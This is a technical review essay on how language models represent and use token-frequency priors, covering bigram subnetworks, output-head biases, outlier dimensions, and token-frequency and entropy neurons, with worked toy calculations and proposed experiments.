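Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses a language model as the decoder. The experimenter copies a hidden state into a different prompt, and the model answers a question about it in words. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers reflect the state or the model's biases. For example, they took the state for "broccoli" from the prompt "Here is a purple broccoli" and copied it over the placeholder x in "The color of x is green or purple?". The faithful answer is "purple", but the model often answered "green".

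Across four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, faithfulness was on average 18.84 per cent lower for nouns where the model had a clear preference for one colour than for nouns where it had none. When it had a clear preference, Llama3-8B chose the colour in the source prompt only 23 per cent of the time, although it had just two options.

Frequency here means how often a noun and a colour occur together. Gong and colleagues counted these pairs in a sample of web text that approximates Llama's training data. In Llama3.2-1B, when the gap between the two colours' counts grew by one standard deviation, the odds of a biased preference rose about ninefold. But the counts separated biased from unbiased nouns only moderately well, with a score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A preference for "green" over "purple" for broccoli also doesn't show that the model prefers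 common tokens such as "the".

The case is still relevant, because it shows a decoder supplying a default where the state should have determined the answer. Gong and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the model's preference in a prompt that simply names the broccoli:

corrected logits = (1 + α) × patched logits − α × unpatched logits

With this correction, Llama3-8B gave the colour in the source prompt 56 per cent of the time. This could be because the states contained the right colour all along, or because the correction merely pushed answers away from the common colour, since the right answer in this test was always the less common one. A test with both common and uncommon colours as correct answers would be more convincing.

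### An experiment that would decide

A lens alone cannot show whether the frequency comes from the model or from the lens. If every early state contained the same frequency vector f, the tuned lens would turn it into the constant A f, and nobody could distinguish it from a constant learned in the lens's bias b. Answering the question therefore requires an experiment that intervenes on the model itself.

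A useful first step would be to replace the trained offset with the average of what the later layers add, which requires no training. If the lens then shows common tokens at layer 1, even when it receives the same average state for every prompt, the preference could be the model's own but come from later layers. If the common tokens appear only with the trained offset, the lens is the most likely source.

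The decisive test is to find the direction in the early residual stream that best separates common from rare tokens, then set its strength to zero, reverse it and double it in the running model. The experimenter would measure whether the final logits shift in proportion to log token frequency, and whether they shift more than after equally large changes in random directions. A second run, with the later layers' additions frozen at their original values, would show how much of the shift reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream and how much depends on later layers responding to the change.

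If early layers make a frequency guess that the model uses, weakening that guess should make common tokens less likely at the output, probably most of all in short prompts that leave many continuations open. If weakening random directions lowers the probability of common tokens at least as much, that would be strong evidence against such a guess. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

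## The first layer predicts from the current token

The current token, the last one in the text so far, provides very little context but already narrows down what can follow.

A bigram prediction is the distribution of the next token given only the current one. For a current token a and a next token b, it is

P(b | a) = count(a b) / count(a)

In an invented corpus of a million tokens, "the" occurs 50,000 times, "of" 25,000 times and "of the" 7,500 times. The unigram probability of "the" is 0.05, whatever token comes before it. The bigram probability of "the" after "of" is 7,500 / 25,000, or 0.30.

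| Current token | Unigram probability of "the" next | Bigram probability of "the" next |
|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| "the" | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| "United" | 0.05 | 0.01 |

After "of", both predictors rank "the" first, so the top-1 prediction doesn't distinguish them. After "the" or "United", only the unigram predictor still does.

Averages don't distinguish them either. Weighting each bigram distribution by how often its current token occurs gives back the unigram distribution:

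Σ P(a) P(b | a) = P(b), summed over all current tokens a

So a layer that predicted bigrams and a layer that always output the unigram distribution would both pass the average-probability check that Gupta and colleagues ran on the tuned lens.

### Finding a bigram subnetwork

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen looked for a subset of the model's weights that produces bigram predictions when all the other weights are set to zero. They call this subset a bigram subnetwork.

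They found such subsets with a method called continuous sparsification. The weights stay frozen, and each one gets a multiplier between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the multipliers, to minimise

CrossEntropy(bigram distribution, masked model's output) + λ × average multiplier

The second term penalises every weight that stays switched on, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The method gradually pushes the multipliers towards 0 or 1 to produce a list of weights to keep. The embedding table, the unembedding and the normalisation weights always stay in place.

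The researchers applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and to GPT-2 models with up to 774 million. They scored each subnetwork by how well its surprisals correlated with those of true bigram statistics. The best subnetwork in each model reached a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99, whereas the full models reached only 0.58 to 0.74. About 10 million weights were enough regardless of model size. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17 per cent of those outside the embeddings, still reached 0.959.

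This tiny subnetwork generates text such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time". Most neighbouring words fit together, but the whole makes no sense, as one would expect from a bigram model.

The first feed-forward block held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other part of the model. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, feed-forward blocks held 82 per cent of the subnetwork's weights and attention held the rest. This suits the task, since a bigram prediction uses only the current token and a feed-forward block processes each position separately.

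### From the current token to the next one

Chang and Bergen also measured what the first layer does in the full model. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from its states to the token embeddings and another to the final states. They then calculated the median angle by which each map rotates a vector. A small angle means the two sets of states represent information along similar directions.

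In GPT-2 large, the angle between the hidden states and the final states falls from 70.5 degrees at the embeddings to 46.3 degrees after the first of 36 layers, about a third of the total turn. The states are then 56.2 degrees from the embeddings. The bigram subnetwork of Pythia-160M makes a similar turn by itself, from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees from its own final states. A random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each block turns the states much less. In Pythia-1B, the bigram subnetwork reproduces the turn less fully.

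These angles show that the first layer moves states towards the coordinates in which the model represents next tokens. They don't show which next tokens a state makes more likely, so they are consistent with bigram prediction but don't establish it.

Larger models provide indirect evidence that early layers work on very local context. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a module that lets a transformer look up a stored vector for the last two or three tokens. In a 12-layer test model, a single Engram module lowered the loss most at layer 2 and progressively less at deeper layers. The paper also compares 27-billion-parameter models with and without Engram. Under the logit lens, the early layers of the model with Engram were closer to its final output.

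The researchers argue that, with the table, the early layers no longer have to recognise short sequences of tokens. They illustrate this recognition with an earlier Patchscopes result for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The states from layers 1 and 2 decode to a country in the United Kingdom, and only the state from layer 6 decodes to Diana. The explanation is plausible, but Engram's table holds learned vectors, not counts of what comes next. Early layers could identify the current word or phrase without predicting the next one.

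### Removing the subnetwork

To test whether the model depends on its bigram subnetwork, *Bigram Subnetworks* removed those weights. The loss rose sharply, while removing the same number of random weights from the same blocks had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large continued a sample prompt with only line breaks.

The researchers conclude that bigram subnetworks are necessary for reasonable next-token predictions. The experiment shows that these weights are necessary, but it is less clear that the bigram prediction is. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so damage there can disrupt computations unrelated to bigrams. The random weights are also a weak control. They match the subnetwork in number and location, but a search for weights that produce good predictions will probably select unusually influential ones. A stronger control would remove a subnetwork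 that the same method found for a different simple task.

Chang and Bergen used their method to prune models to small subnetworks that imitate the full model's output as closely as possible. In Pythia-1B, one of these contained 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Again, the overlap may mean that bigram prediction is central to the model, or only that both searches picked influential weights.

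In the pruning experiment, subnetworks limited to a few weights produced surprisals that correlated better with bigram statistics than with the model they were meant to imitate. So when capacity is very limited, predicting from the current token is a good approximation to the full model. Bigram prediction is therefore a plausible candidate for what a single layer could achieve, although a pruned network and an early layer operate under different constraints.

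### The same concentration in untrained models

Chang and Bergen also searched for bigram subnetworks in untrained, randomly initialised models. The weights the method selected were again concentrated in the first feed-forward block, and training cannot have caused that concentration in these models.

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) showed that a well-chosen mask makes an untrained image classifier far more accurate than chance. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reported masks that made a random network match the performance of a trained one.

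Comparing several versions of each model helps separate the effects of the search from those of training. The table shows the correlation with bigram surprisals when there is no penalty on the number of weights kept.

| Version of the model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a fully random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
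| Subnetwork of random layers, with trained embedding and unembedding | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embedding and unembedding, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embedding and unembedding, joined by a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

Random layers do about as well as trained ones with the trained embedding and unembedding, so much of what the search uses is in those two tables and not in the first layer's weights. The tables aren't enough by themselves, since the correlation is much lower with no layers between them.

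The concentration in the first feed-forward block is therefore poor evidence that trained models make bigram predictions there. The researchers suggest that the concentration may come from the architecture combined with the next-token loss, perhaps because gradients are larger in earlier layers. If so, the method would tend to select weights in the first block whether or not the trained model used them for bigrams. Measuring the rotation in the full model requires no mask, so that evidence doesn't have this weakness.

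The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the tuned lens. A fitted map can often produce bigram-like predictions directly from the embeddings, so layer 1 may not have computed the ones that the lens finds there. Chang and Bergen call the tuned lens a potentially "overly strong probe" for this reason, and they explicitly do not claim that language models make intermediate bigram predictions.

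### Order in training and order in depth

Frequency statistics also appear in a characteristic order during training. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models from scratch, two of them transformers, and compared their outputs with corpus statistics at about 200 points in training. The outputs first approached the unigram distribution, then the bigram distribution, and then moved away from both. The models followed this pattern even when it made their predictions worse. Early in training, for example, one model's predictions for the rare word "lollipop" became worse than random guessing as they shifted towards the word's low corpus frequency.

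In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same progression in more than 1,400 saved versions of models. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two non-transformer architectures. As training went on, their predictions correlated best with statistics of longer and longer sequences, up to five words, the longest tested.

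It is tempting to assume that a trained model repeats this sequence from layer to layer, with unigrams first, then bigrams, then longer patterns. But the order in which a model learns something doesn't determine where it stores it. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived what a simplified transformer without feed-forward blocks learns in its first training steps. After s steps with learning rate η, its output matrix is approximately s η B, where

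B_ab = P(a) P(b | a) − P(a) / V

and V is the size of the vocabulary. Apart from the last term, which centres each row on zero, B is a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs. In this model, the earliest bigram knowledge is in the final matrix, after every layer. The attention layers develop more slowly, and all of them start out with approximately the same weights.

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing a trigger token. Half the time, a fixed generic token followed the trigger. Otherwise, the next token was one that the model had to find in the context. The model learned to predict the generic token first, but stored this association in the second of its two feed-forward blocks. When the researchers removed that block, the model gave the token from the context a probability of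 about 0.98.

Their work on Pythia-1B suggests that large models can also hold such associations outside the first layer. After "Madrid is located in", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" only 0.079. Simplifying some of its feed-forward weights lowered "the" to 0.027 and raised "Spain" to 0.300. Earlier work had found that this technique helps most in relatively deep layers.

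Models also retain bigram information after their outputs diverge from bigram statistics. In Pythia-1B, the bigram subnetworks were most accurate for their size at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's output had been closest to bigram statistics.

### What an early default would look like

Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers fall back on corpus frequencies, starting from a predictor that has no information about the prompt. Layer 1 does have the current token, so by the same argument its best strategy is at least a bigram prediction, such as "the" after "of" but "States" after "United". One round of attention could also add information from earlier tokens.

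If layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B predicted the token that most often follows the current one, that would fit the fact that common tokens make up 75 per cent of its predictions. It would not fit the fact that nearly all of its rarer predictions change in later layers, since many of them, such as "States" after "United", should survive.

A direct test would compare the lens's distribution for each prompt with the unigram distribution and with the bigram distribution for that prompt's last token. Gupta and colleagues compared early predictions only with token frequencies. The test would also have to apply the lens to the embeddings, to separate what layer 1 adds from what the lens can extract without it.

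Early states are therefore better described as decoding to what usually follows the current token than as defaulting to unigram frequencies. They come close to unigram frequencies only when the current token reveals little about the next one. This is still a frequency prior, but over pairs of tokens, and it describes only what the states decode to. The removal experiments show that the model needs the weights that can produce bigram predictions, but they don't show that later layers use such a prediction as a default.

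## A bias in the output head that encodes word frequency

A frequency prior can also enter at the unembedding, which turns the final state into logits. A prior that enters there does not depend on information from the early layers.

### Splitting a prediction into context and frequency

Some models add a bias b to the logits, with one learned number per vocabulary token. If h is the normalised final state, the prediction is softmax(W_U h + b). Since exp(x + y) = exp(x) exp(y), Meister and colleagues rewrite it as a product:

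p_i ∝ exp(w_i · h) × exp(b_i)

Here w_i is token i's row of the unembedding, also called its output vector. Only the first factor depends on the prompt. If b_i is the log of token i's corpus frequency, then exp(b_i) is that frequency, and the model outputs the unigram distribution whenever the first factor is the same for every token.

Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens and the prompt "The capital of France is".

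| Token | Frequency, exp(b) | Context factor | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| "city" | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| "Paris" | 0.01 | 200 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The bias gives "Paris" a 90-fold disadvantage against "the", but a context factor of 200 overcomes it. With a factor of 50, "the" would still rank first. Without the bias, "Paris" would have a probability of 0.99.

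Adding a constant vector m to every final state h and subtracting W_U m from the bias b leaves all predictions unchanged. A model can therefore encode word frequency in b, in a constant part of h, or in both, and its output does not determine which.

### Starting training from corpus frequencies

Meister and colleagues trained translation models in which b started at the log unigram distribution, and compared them with models in which b started at zero or was absent. They paired English with German, Afrikaans and Rundi, and ran each condition five times. The unigram start gave comparable or better final scores on five of six datasets, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. It also led to higher scores earlier in training on five of the six. They did not test ordinary language models.

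They then removed the bias from a trained German–English model. The model had given higher probabilities to frequent correct tokens than to rare ones, and removing the bias reversed this trend. They suggest that the rest of the network may specialise in things other than frequency. The reversal is weak evidence for that, because it largely follows from the arithmetic. Context helps most with rare tokens, so the log probability of a correct token rises more slowly than its log frequency. Removing the bias subtracts the full log frequency, which turns the slope negative.

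The bias hardly moved from its initial value during training. Models that started with b at zero still learned to output the unigram distribution early on, so they must have stored word frequency elsewhere.

That is compatible with how a bias trains. As with the tuned lens's offset, training settles when two averages match. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) identifies these for an output bias as the model's average prediction for a token and the token's share of the corpus. This condition applies to the whole model's average prediction, so b itself need not contain the frequencies.

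Adam, the usual optimiser, disturbs this balance for rare tokens. It divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. That estimate is largest just after a token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward update that the appearance produces. For a simpler relative of Adam with a common setting, Kar's formula implies that a token appearing once every 20 training steps ends up at about 77 per cent of its corpus share, and one appearing every 200 steps at about 3 per cent. The prior would then fall more steeply from common to rare tokens than the corpus frequencies do. But large models train on batches of millions of tokens, so only extremely rare tokens would go that many steps between appearances.

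### Removing the bias from BERT and GPT-2

GPT-2's output head has no bias b, but its final layer normalisation ends by adding a learned vector, b_LN. Because the unembedding is linear, b_LN adds a fixed amount, w_i · b_LN, to token i's logit whatever the prompt. In the largest GPT-2, b_LN has 1,600 entries for 50,257 tokens, so it can't set each token's offset independently. It can encode frequency only if the output vectors w_i are ordered roughly by frequency along some direction.

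Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that b_LN, a bias in the output head, encodes word frequency. They ran 5,000 web texts through GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in masked words, and averaged each model's predictions with and without b_LN. Removing it lowered the probability of common words and raised that of rare ones. The table gives the KL divergence between the average prediction and the corpus frequencies, and the rank correlation between w_i · b_LN and frequency.

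| Model | Divergence, intact | Divergence without b_LN | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Removing b_LN is an intervention, so the result supports the claim that a model uses a frequency default, at least in GPT-2 small. The usual objections to ablation are weak here because only the unembedding and the softmax come after b_LN. No later component can compensate for its removal or behave abnormally on an unfamiliar input.

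In the two largest GPT-2 models, the bias b_LN still orders tokens by frequency, but removing it changes little. This is possible because a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between tokens. Without b_LN, the models' average predictions stay close to corpus frequencies, so most of their frequency information must be somewhere else.

The bias also changes with the training data. After GPT-2 small was trained further on machine learning abstracts, the bias's correlation with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with frequencies in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

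Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the frequency term is absent from the state before the head adds it. In BERT base, the average absolute cosine similarity between that state and b_LN was only 0.08. This gives their claim only limited support, because random vectors with the same number of dimensions would average about 0.03, and a long state vector can shift the logits considerably even at a small cosine.

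They also multiplied b_LN by a factor λ between 0 and 1 while GPT-2 continued ten-word openings. They measured diversity as the share of distinct sequences among all sequences of one to four words, and quality with MAUVE, which scores similarity to human text from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 XL, λ = 0.7 raised diversity from 0.47 to 0.49 and MAUVE from 0.90 to 0.92. Removing the bias entirely raised diversity to 0.53 but lowered MAUVE to 0.86. In GPT-2 small, λ = 0.6 raised diversity from 0.49 to 0.59 but lowered MAUVE from 0.85 to 0.18, and removing the bias entirely lowered diversity to 0.32.

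The gain in quality also depended on the sampling method. In these runs, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90 per cent of the probability. When it sampled from the full distribution instead, halving the bias in GPT-2 XL lowered MAUVE from 0.82 to 0.61. The cutoff probably discards many of the unsuitable rare tokens that a weaker bias promotes.

### Where the frequency term goes in newer models

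Most recent models have no b_LN. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) gives Llama 4 and Qwen3 as examples of models with RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that only rescales the vector:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²))

Here γ is a learned rescaling and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The unembedding usually has no bias either, so no parameter adds a fixed amount to each logit. But a constant part of the final state can do the same job. If m is the average normalised final state and δ is a prompt's deviation from it, then

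W_U h = W_U m + W_U δ

and W_U m acts as a bias. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derive from this that the log of a token's average predicted probability is approximately w_i · m plus a constant. The derivation treats the log of an average as the average of the logs, which is accurate only when the logits vary little.

In four GPT-style models, a linear function of the output vectors explained 86 to 89 per cent of the variation in these log probabilities. Cho and colleagues then edited the output vectors of chosen tokens to raise or lower their average probability by up to 20 times. The results missed the target by an average factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2 small and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL. These models all have a b_LN, which is part of m, so the experiment doesn't show that a model without one develops the same mechanism. *On the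 Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) does link the average final state to token frequency in newer models.

The most direct evidence comes from Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They define outlier dimensions as dimensions of the last-layer state with values among the most extreme 1 per cent for at least half of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments. They set these dimensions to zero in eight models, five of which have RMSNorm and no normalisation bias.

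| Model with RMSNorm | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact and ablated | Distinct tokens predicted, intact and ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6%, 41.9% | 6,334, 7,098 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 49.2%, 41.8% | 8,034, 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1%, 41.0% | 8,317, 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9%, 32.2% | 8,171, 11,233 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4%, 48.0% | 8,229, 8,539 |

Removing the same number of random dimensions barely changed accuracy, but this is a weak control because outlier dimensions have much larger values by definition. The models' predictions from the outlier dimensions alone are better evidence. When the researchers kept only the 12 outlier dimensions in Llama3-8B and zeroed the other 4,084, the model predicted "in" for 15,172 of the fragments and a comma for 10,063. In the same test, OLMo2-13B predicted "the" for 21,532.

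Macocco and colleagues also found that the outlier dimensions keep favouring common tokens even when the context calls for a different one. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", whether correctly or not, these dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the", but the remaining dimensions support "States" strongly enough to outweigh them. As in the "Paris" example, the context term is large enough to overcome a constant default.

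Gemma and two of the models with a normalisation bias, OPT-13B and StableLM-12B, did not fit the pattern, so some models must match corpus frequencies in other ways.

In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculated which final state would best reproduce the log token frequencies of a large corpus in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. They split the unembedding into its singular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits, and removed these from the calculated state one at a time. Removing the strongest or the weakest directions had the largest effect on the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens. This shows where the matrix can encode frequency, but because the researchers constructed the state, it doesn't show how much the model uses those directions.

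Giving a model an explicit output bias may not remove the constant part of its state. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) trained a small recurrent network with RMSNorm. It is not a transformer, but its average state decodes to very common tokens such as the comma, "and" and "the". Adding a trainable output bias to a smaller version shortened the average state by only 6 per cent, although the bias learned to favour the same tokens. Wang suggests that the constant part also helps keep the normalisation stable.

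A model without an output bias needs another way to keep the logits of tokens that never occur in training very low. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) expect the output vectors of these tokens to share a direction. They interpret this direction as a learned constant, present in both the residual stream and these output vectors, that lowers the tokens' logits.

### Why an output prior is not an early guess

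b_LN is a stored parameter that the model adds after the last layer, and it would be the same even if layer 1 produced noise. The frequency term it adds to the output therefore cannot be carried over from the early guesses of common tokens that Gupta and colleagues found.

Word-frequency information from the output head can also appear to come from early layers when they are read with the logit lens, because the lens reuses the output head and so adds b_LN to every early state it decodes.

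In models with RMSNorm, the constant arrives through the residual stream, so early layers could contribute to it, but the available evidence points mostly to late ones. Macocco and colleagues found that most of the last layer's outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. In Llama3-8B, they traced the extreme values to large weights in the last feed-forward block.

A constant in the early layers may also serve a purpose other than prediction. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) studied the average residual stream in Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model in which every layer adds a small constant to the stream. Removing this average direction at layer 6 changed the final prediction by a KL divergence of 1.43, against 0.02 for an equally large change in a random direction. Yet from layer 2 to layer 18, the average had a cosine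 similarity of at most 0.15 with any token's output vector. Tuomi's experiments indicate that it serves as a reference level that keeps most feed-forward neurons switched off. An experimenter who removed it and saw the output change could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had removed an early prediction.

A preference for common tokens in both the early layers and the final output can also have a shared cause. Since the tuned lens learns to match the model's output, its early-layer predictions and the final output would both favour common tokens even if the early layers passed no such preference on to the output.

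Researchers could measure the early layers' contribution more directly. The final state is the sum of what all the layers add, so for a fixed normalisation scale, the constant W_U m splits into one part per layer. The size of layer 1's part would show how much of the output's frequency term begins there. Even if that part were large, it would be the same for every prompt, whereas the early predictions depend on the current token.

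## Neurons that move the output towards or away from token frequencies

The frequency bias in the output head is the same for every prompt. A bias that varied with the prompt would be more useful, because corpus frequencies are a good guide to the next token mainly when the prompt reveals little about it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found what they call token frequency neurons, which are in the last feed-forward block and adjust how closely the output follows corpus frequencies.

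### Confidence and closeness to corpus frequencies

The researchers started with Pythia-410M, whose training corpus was public, so they could count its tokens. For 10,000 tokens of web text, they measured the entropy of the model's output distribution q and its divergence from the unigram distribution p, KL(p ‖ q). Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The two measures were negatively correlated, so the model's output tended to be closer to the unigram distribution when the model was less confident.

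Some correlation of this kind would appear even in a model with no frequency mechanism. Take again the vocabulary of "the", "city" and "Paris", where each token is ten times as common as the next and the unigram distribution is about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. An output that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.87, "the" 0.12 and "city" 0.02 has a divergence of 1.95 (using natural logs). An even split between the three tokens has a divergence of only 0.75, although it doesn't depend on token frequency. Anything that flattens a confident prediction can therefore bring it closer to the unigram distribution. An experimenter has to separate this flattening from adjustment for frequency to show that a model does the latter.

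### Isolating the effect that runs through frequency

Stolfo and colleagues did this with a frequency vector v, which has one entry per vocabulary token. Each entry is the token's log frequency minus the average log frequency over the vocabulary of V tokens:

v_i = log p_i − (1/V) Σ log p_j

Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones, in proportion to how far each token's log frequency is from the average.

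For each neuron in the last layer, they first recorded the model's normal logits z. They then fixed the neuron's activation at its average over a sample of text and recorded the new logits z′. Finally, they moved z′ along v until its projection onto v was the same as before the ablation:

z̃ = z′ + [(z · v − z′ · v) / (v · v)] v

The corrected logits z̃ keep every change that the ablation caused except the change along the frequency vector. The average absolute change in loss from z to z′ is the neuron's total effect. The average absolute change from z to z̃ is what remains when the frequency route is closed. The share of the effect that runs through frequency is

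1 − (remaining effect / total effect)

In the three-token vocabulary, v is proportional to (1, 0, −1), and we can use these numbers as v because its length cancels out in the correction. Suppose the correct next token is "Paris" and ablating a neuron changes the logits from (2, 0, 4) to (3, 2, 3). The dot product with v rises from 2 − 4 = −2 to 3 − 3 = 0. Since v · v = 2, the correction adds (−2 − 0)/2 = −1 times v to the ablated logits, which gives (2, 2, 4).

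| | Logits of "the", "city", "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2, 0, 4 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Neuron ablated | 3, 2, 3 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Neuron ablated, frequency part restored | 2, 2, 4 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The total effect is 0.72 and the remaining effect is 0.10, so more than 85 per cent of this neuron's effect runs through frequency. The rest comes from its separate effect on "city".

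In Pythia-410M, several last-layer neurons had a substantial share of their effect through the frequency vector, and ablating them clearly changed the output's divergence from the unigram distribution. Similar neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B had shares of around 0.6. Some other neurons in those two models had negative shares, meaning that their effect grew when they could not act through the frequency vector, because their push along that vector partly cancelled the rest of their effect.

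These experiments are interventions, and very little of the model comes after the last layer, so they are good evidence that these three models adjust for frequency at the output. They also complement the work on the output head's bias. Fixing a neuron at its average keeps its constant contribution, so the measured effect can't be a static bias.

However, the projection onto v counts every vocabulary entry equally, and most entries are rare tokens that the model was unlikely to predict. A neuron that shifted probability only among a few dozen very common words might hardly change the projection, so the measurement could miss it.

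### Neuron 417 and its unexpected sign

Stolfo and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M. When this neuron is more active, the output is closer to the unigram distribution and the model is less confident. Surprisingly, its output weights point against the frequency vector, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones.

They infer that the model is on average biased towards common tokens, even beyond what their frequency warrants, so that it has to suppress them to get closer to the corpus frequencies. A short calculation shows what the sign does imply. If a neuron subtracts a small multiple ε of v from the logits, the divergence changes by approximately

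−ε (Σ q_i v_i − Σ p_i v_i)

The first sum is the average of v under the model's output, and the second is its average under the unigram distribution. Suppressing common tokens therefore reduces the divergence only when the output gives them more probability than the unigram distribution does.

In the three-token example, the unigram average of v is about 0.89. An output with probability 0.98 on "the" and 0.01 on each of the others has an average of 0.97, so suppressing common tokens brings it closer to the unigram distribution. The output that favours "Paris" has an average of −0.75, so the same suppression would move it further from that distribution.

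The model must therefore lean towards common tokens at the positions examined, but it need not do so over all text. The analysis of neuron 417 covers only tokens that the model correctly ranked first. When the next word is "the", a strong lean towards "the" is correct. Averaged over a lot of text, a well-trained model's output should stay close to corpus frequencies. It is therefore fair to say that Pythia-410M over-predicts common tokens at certain positions when this neuron's contribution is removed, but doubtful that the model as a whole does so.

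A result in an appendix to the same paper fits this narrower reading. The model was given 100-token passages, each repeated once, so that it could predict the second copy from the first. Neuron 417 became more active in the second copy, and preventing its activation from rising above its average increased the entropy of the output. So on repeated text the neuron makes the model more confident, the opposite of its effect in the main analysis.

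This reversal may occur because a push against common tokens weakens predictions of common tokens and strengthens predictions of rare ones. In the toy example, subtracting v once from the logits lowers a 0.98 prediction of "the" to 0.91, but raises the 0.87 prediction of "Paris" to 0.98. Repeated text lets the model predict names and other rare words confidently, so the same push would often make it more confident there. If this is right, neuron 417 controls how much the output favors common tokens, and its effect on confidence depends on the prompt.

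### Entropy neurons, which work through normalisation

The same paper explains entropy neurons, which earlier researchers had noticed in GPT-2. These neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly change the logits directly. In GPT-2 small, they write almost entirely to about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream, and the unembedding shrinks those directions nearly to zero.

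Entropy neurons act through the division in the final normalisation. Suppose the state has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The new length is about 14.1, so normalisation shrinks everything else in the state to 71 per cent of its former size. The logits (2, 0, 4) become about (1.4, 0, 2.8). The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.87 to 0.77, but the tokens stay in the same order, whereas a token frequency neuron changes the logits directly and can reorder them.

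To check this mechanism, the researchers ablated neurons while holding the normalisation's divisor fixed. About 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect disappeared in GPT-2 small, Llama2-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Google's Gemma 2B.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) provides further evidence for GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues replaced LayerNorm's variable divisor in GPT-2 medium with a constant and trained the model further until it worked almost as well as before. Ablating its three strongest entropy neurons then no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. However, further training weakened these neurons even when normalisation was left in place, so the constant divisor does not explain all of their lost effect. Baroni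 and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence has other causes too.

Directions that the unembedding shrinks can still influence the prediction directly. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final state of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models along the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, holding the normalisation's divisor fixed. The logits moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the predicted distribution changed several times as much on average. This happened because the few most likely tokens differ from one another along these directions, although the vocabulary as a whole hardly does. Xu did not test entropy neurons, but this kind of direct influence could account for part of the effect in Pythia that normalisation leaves unexplained.

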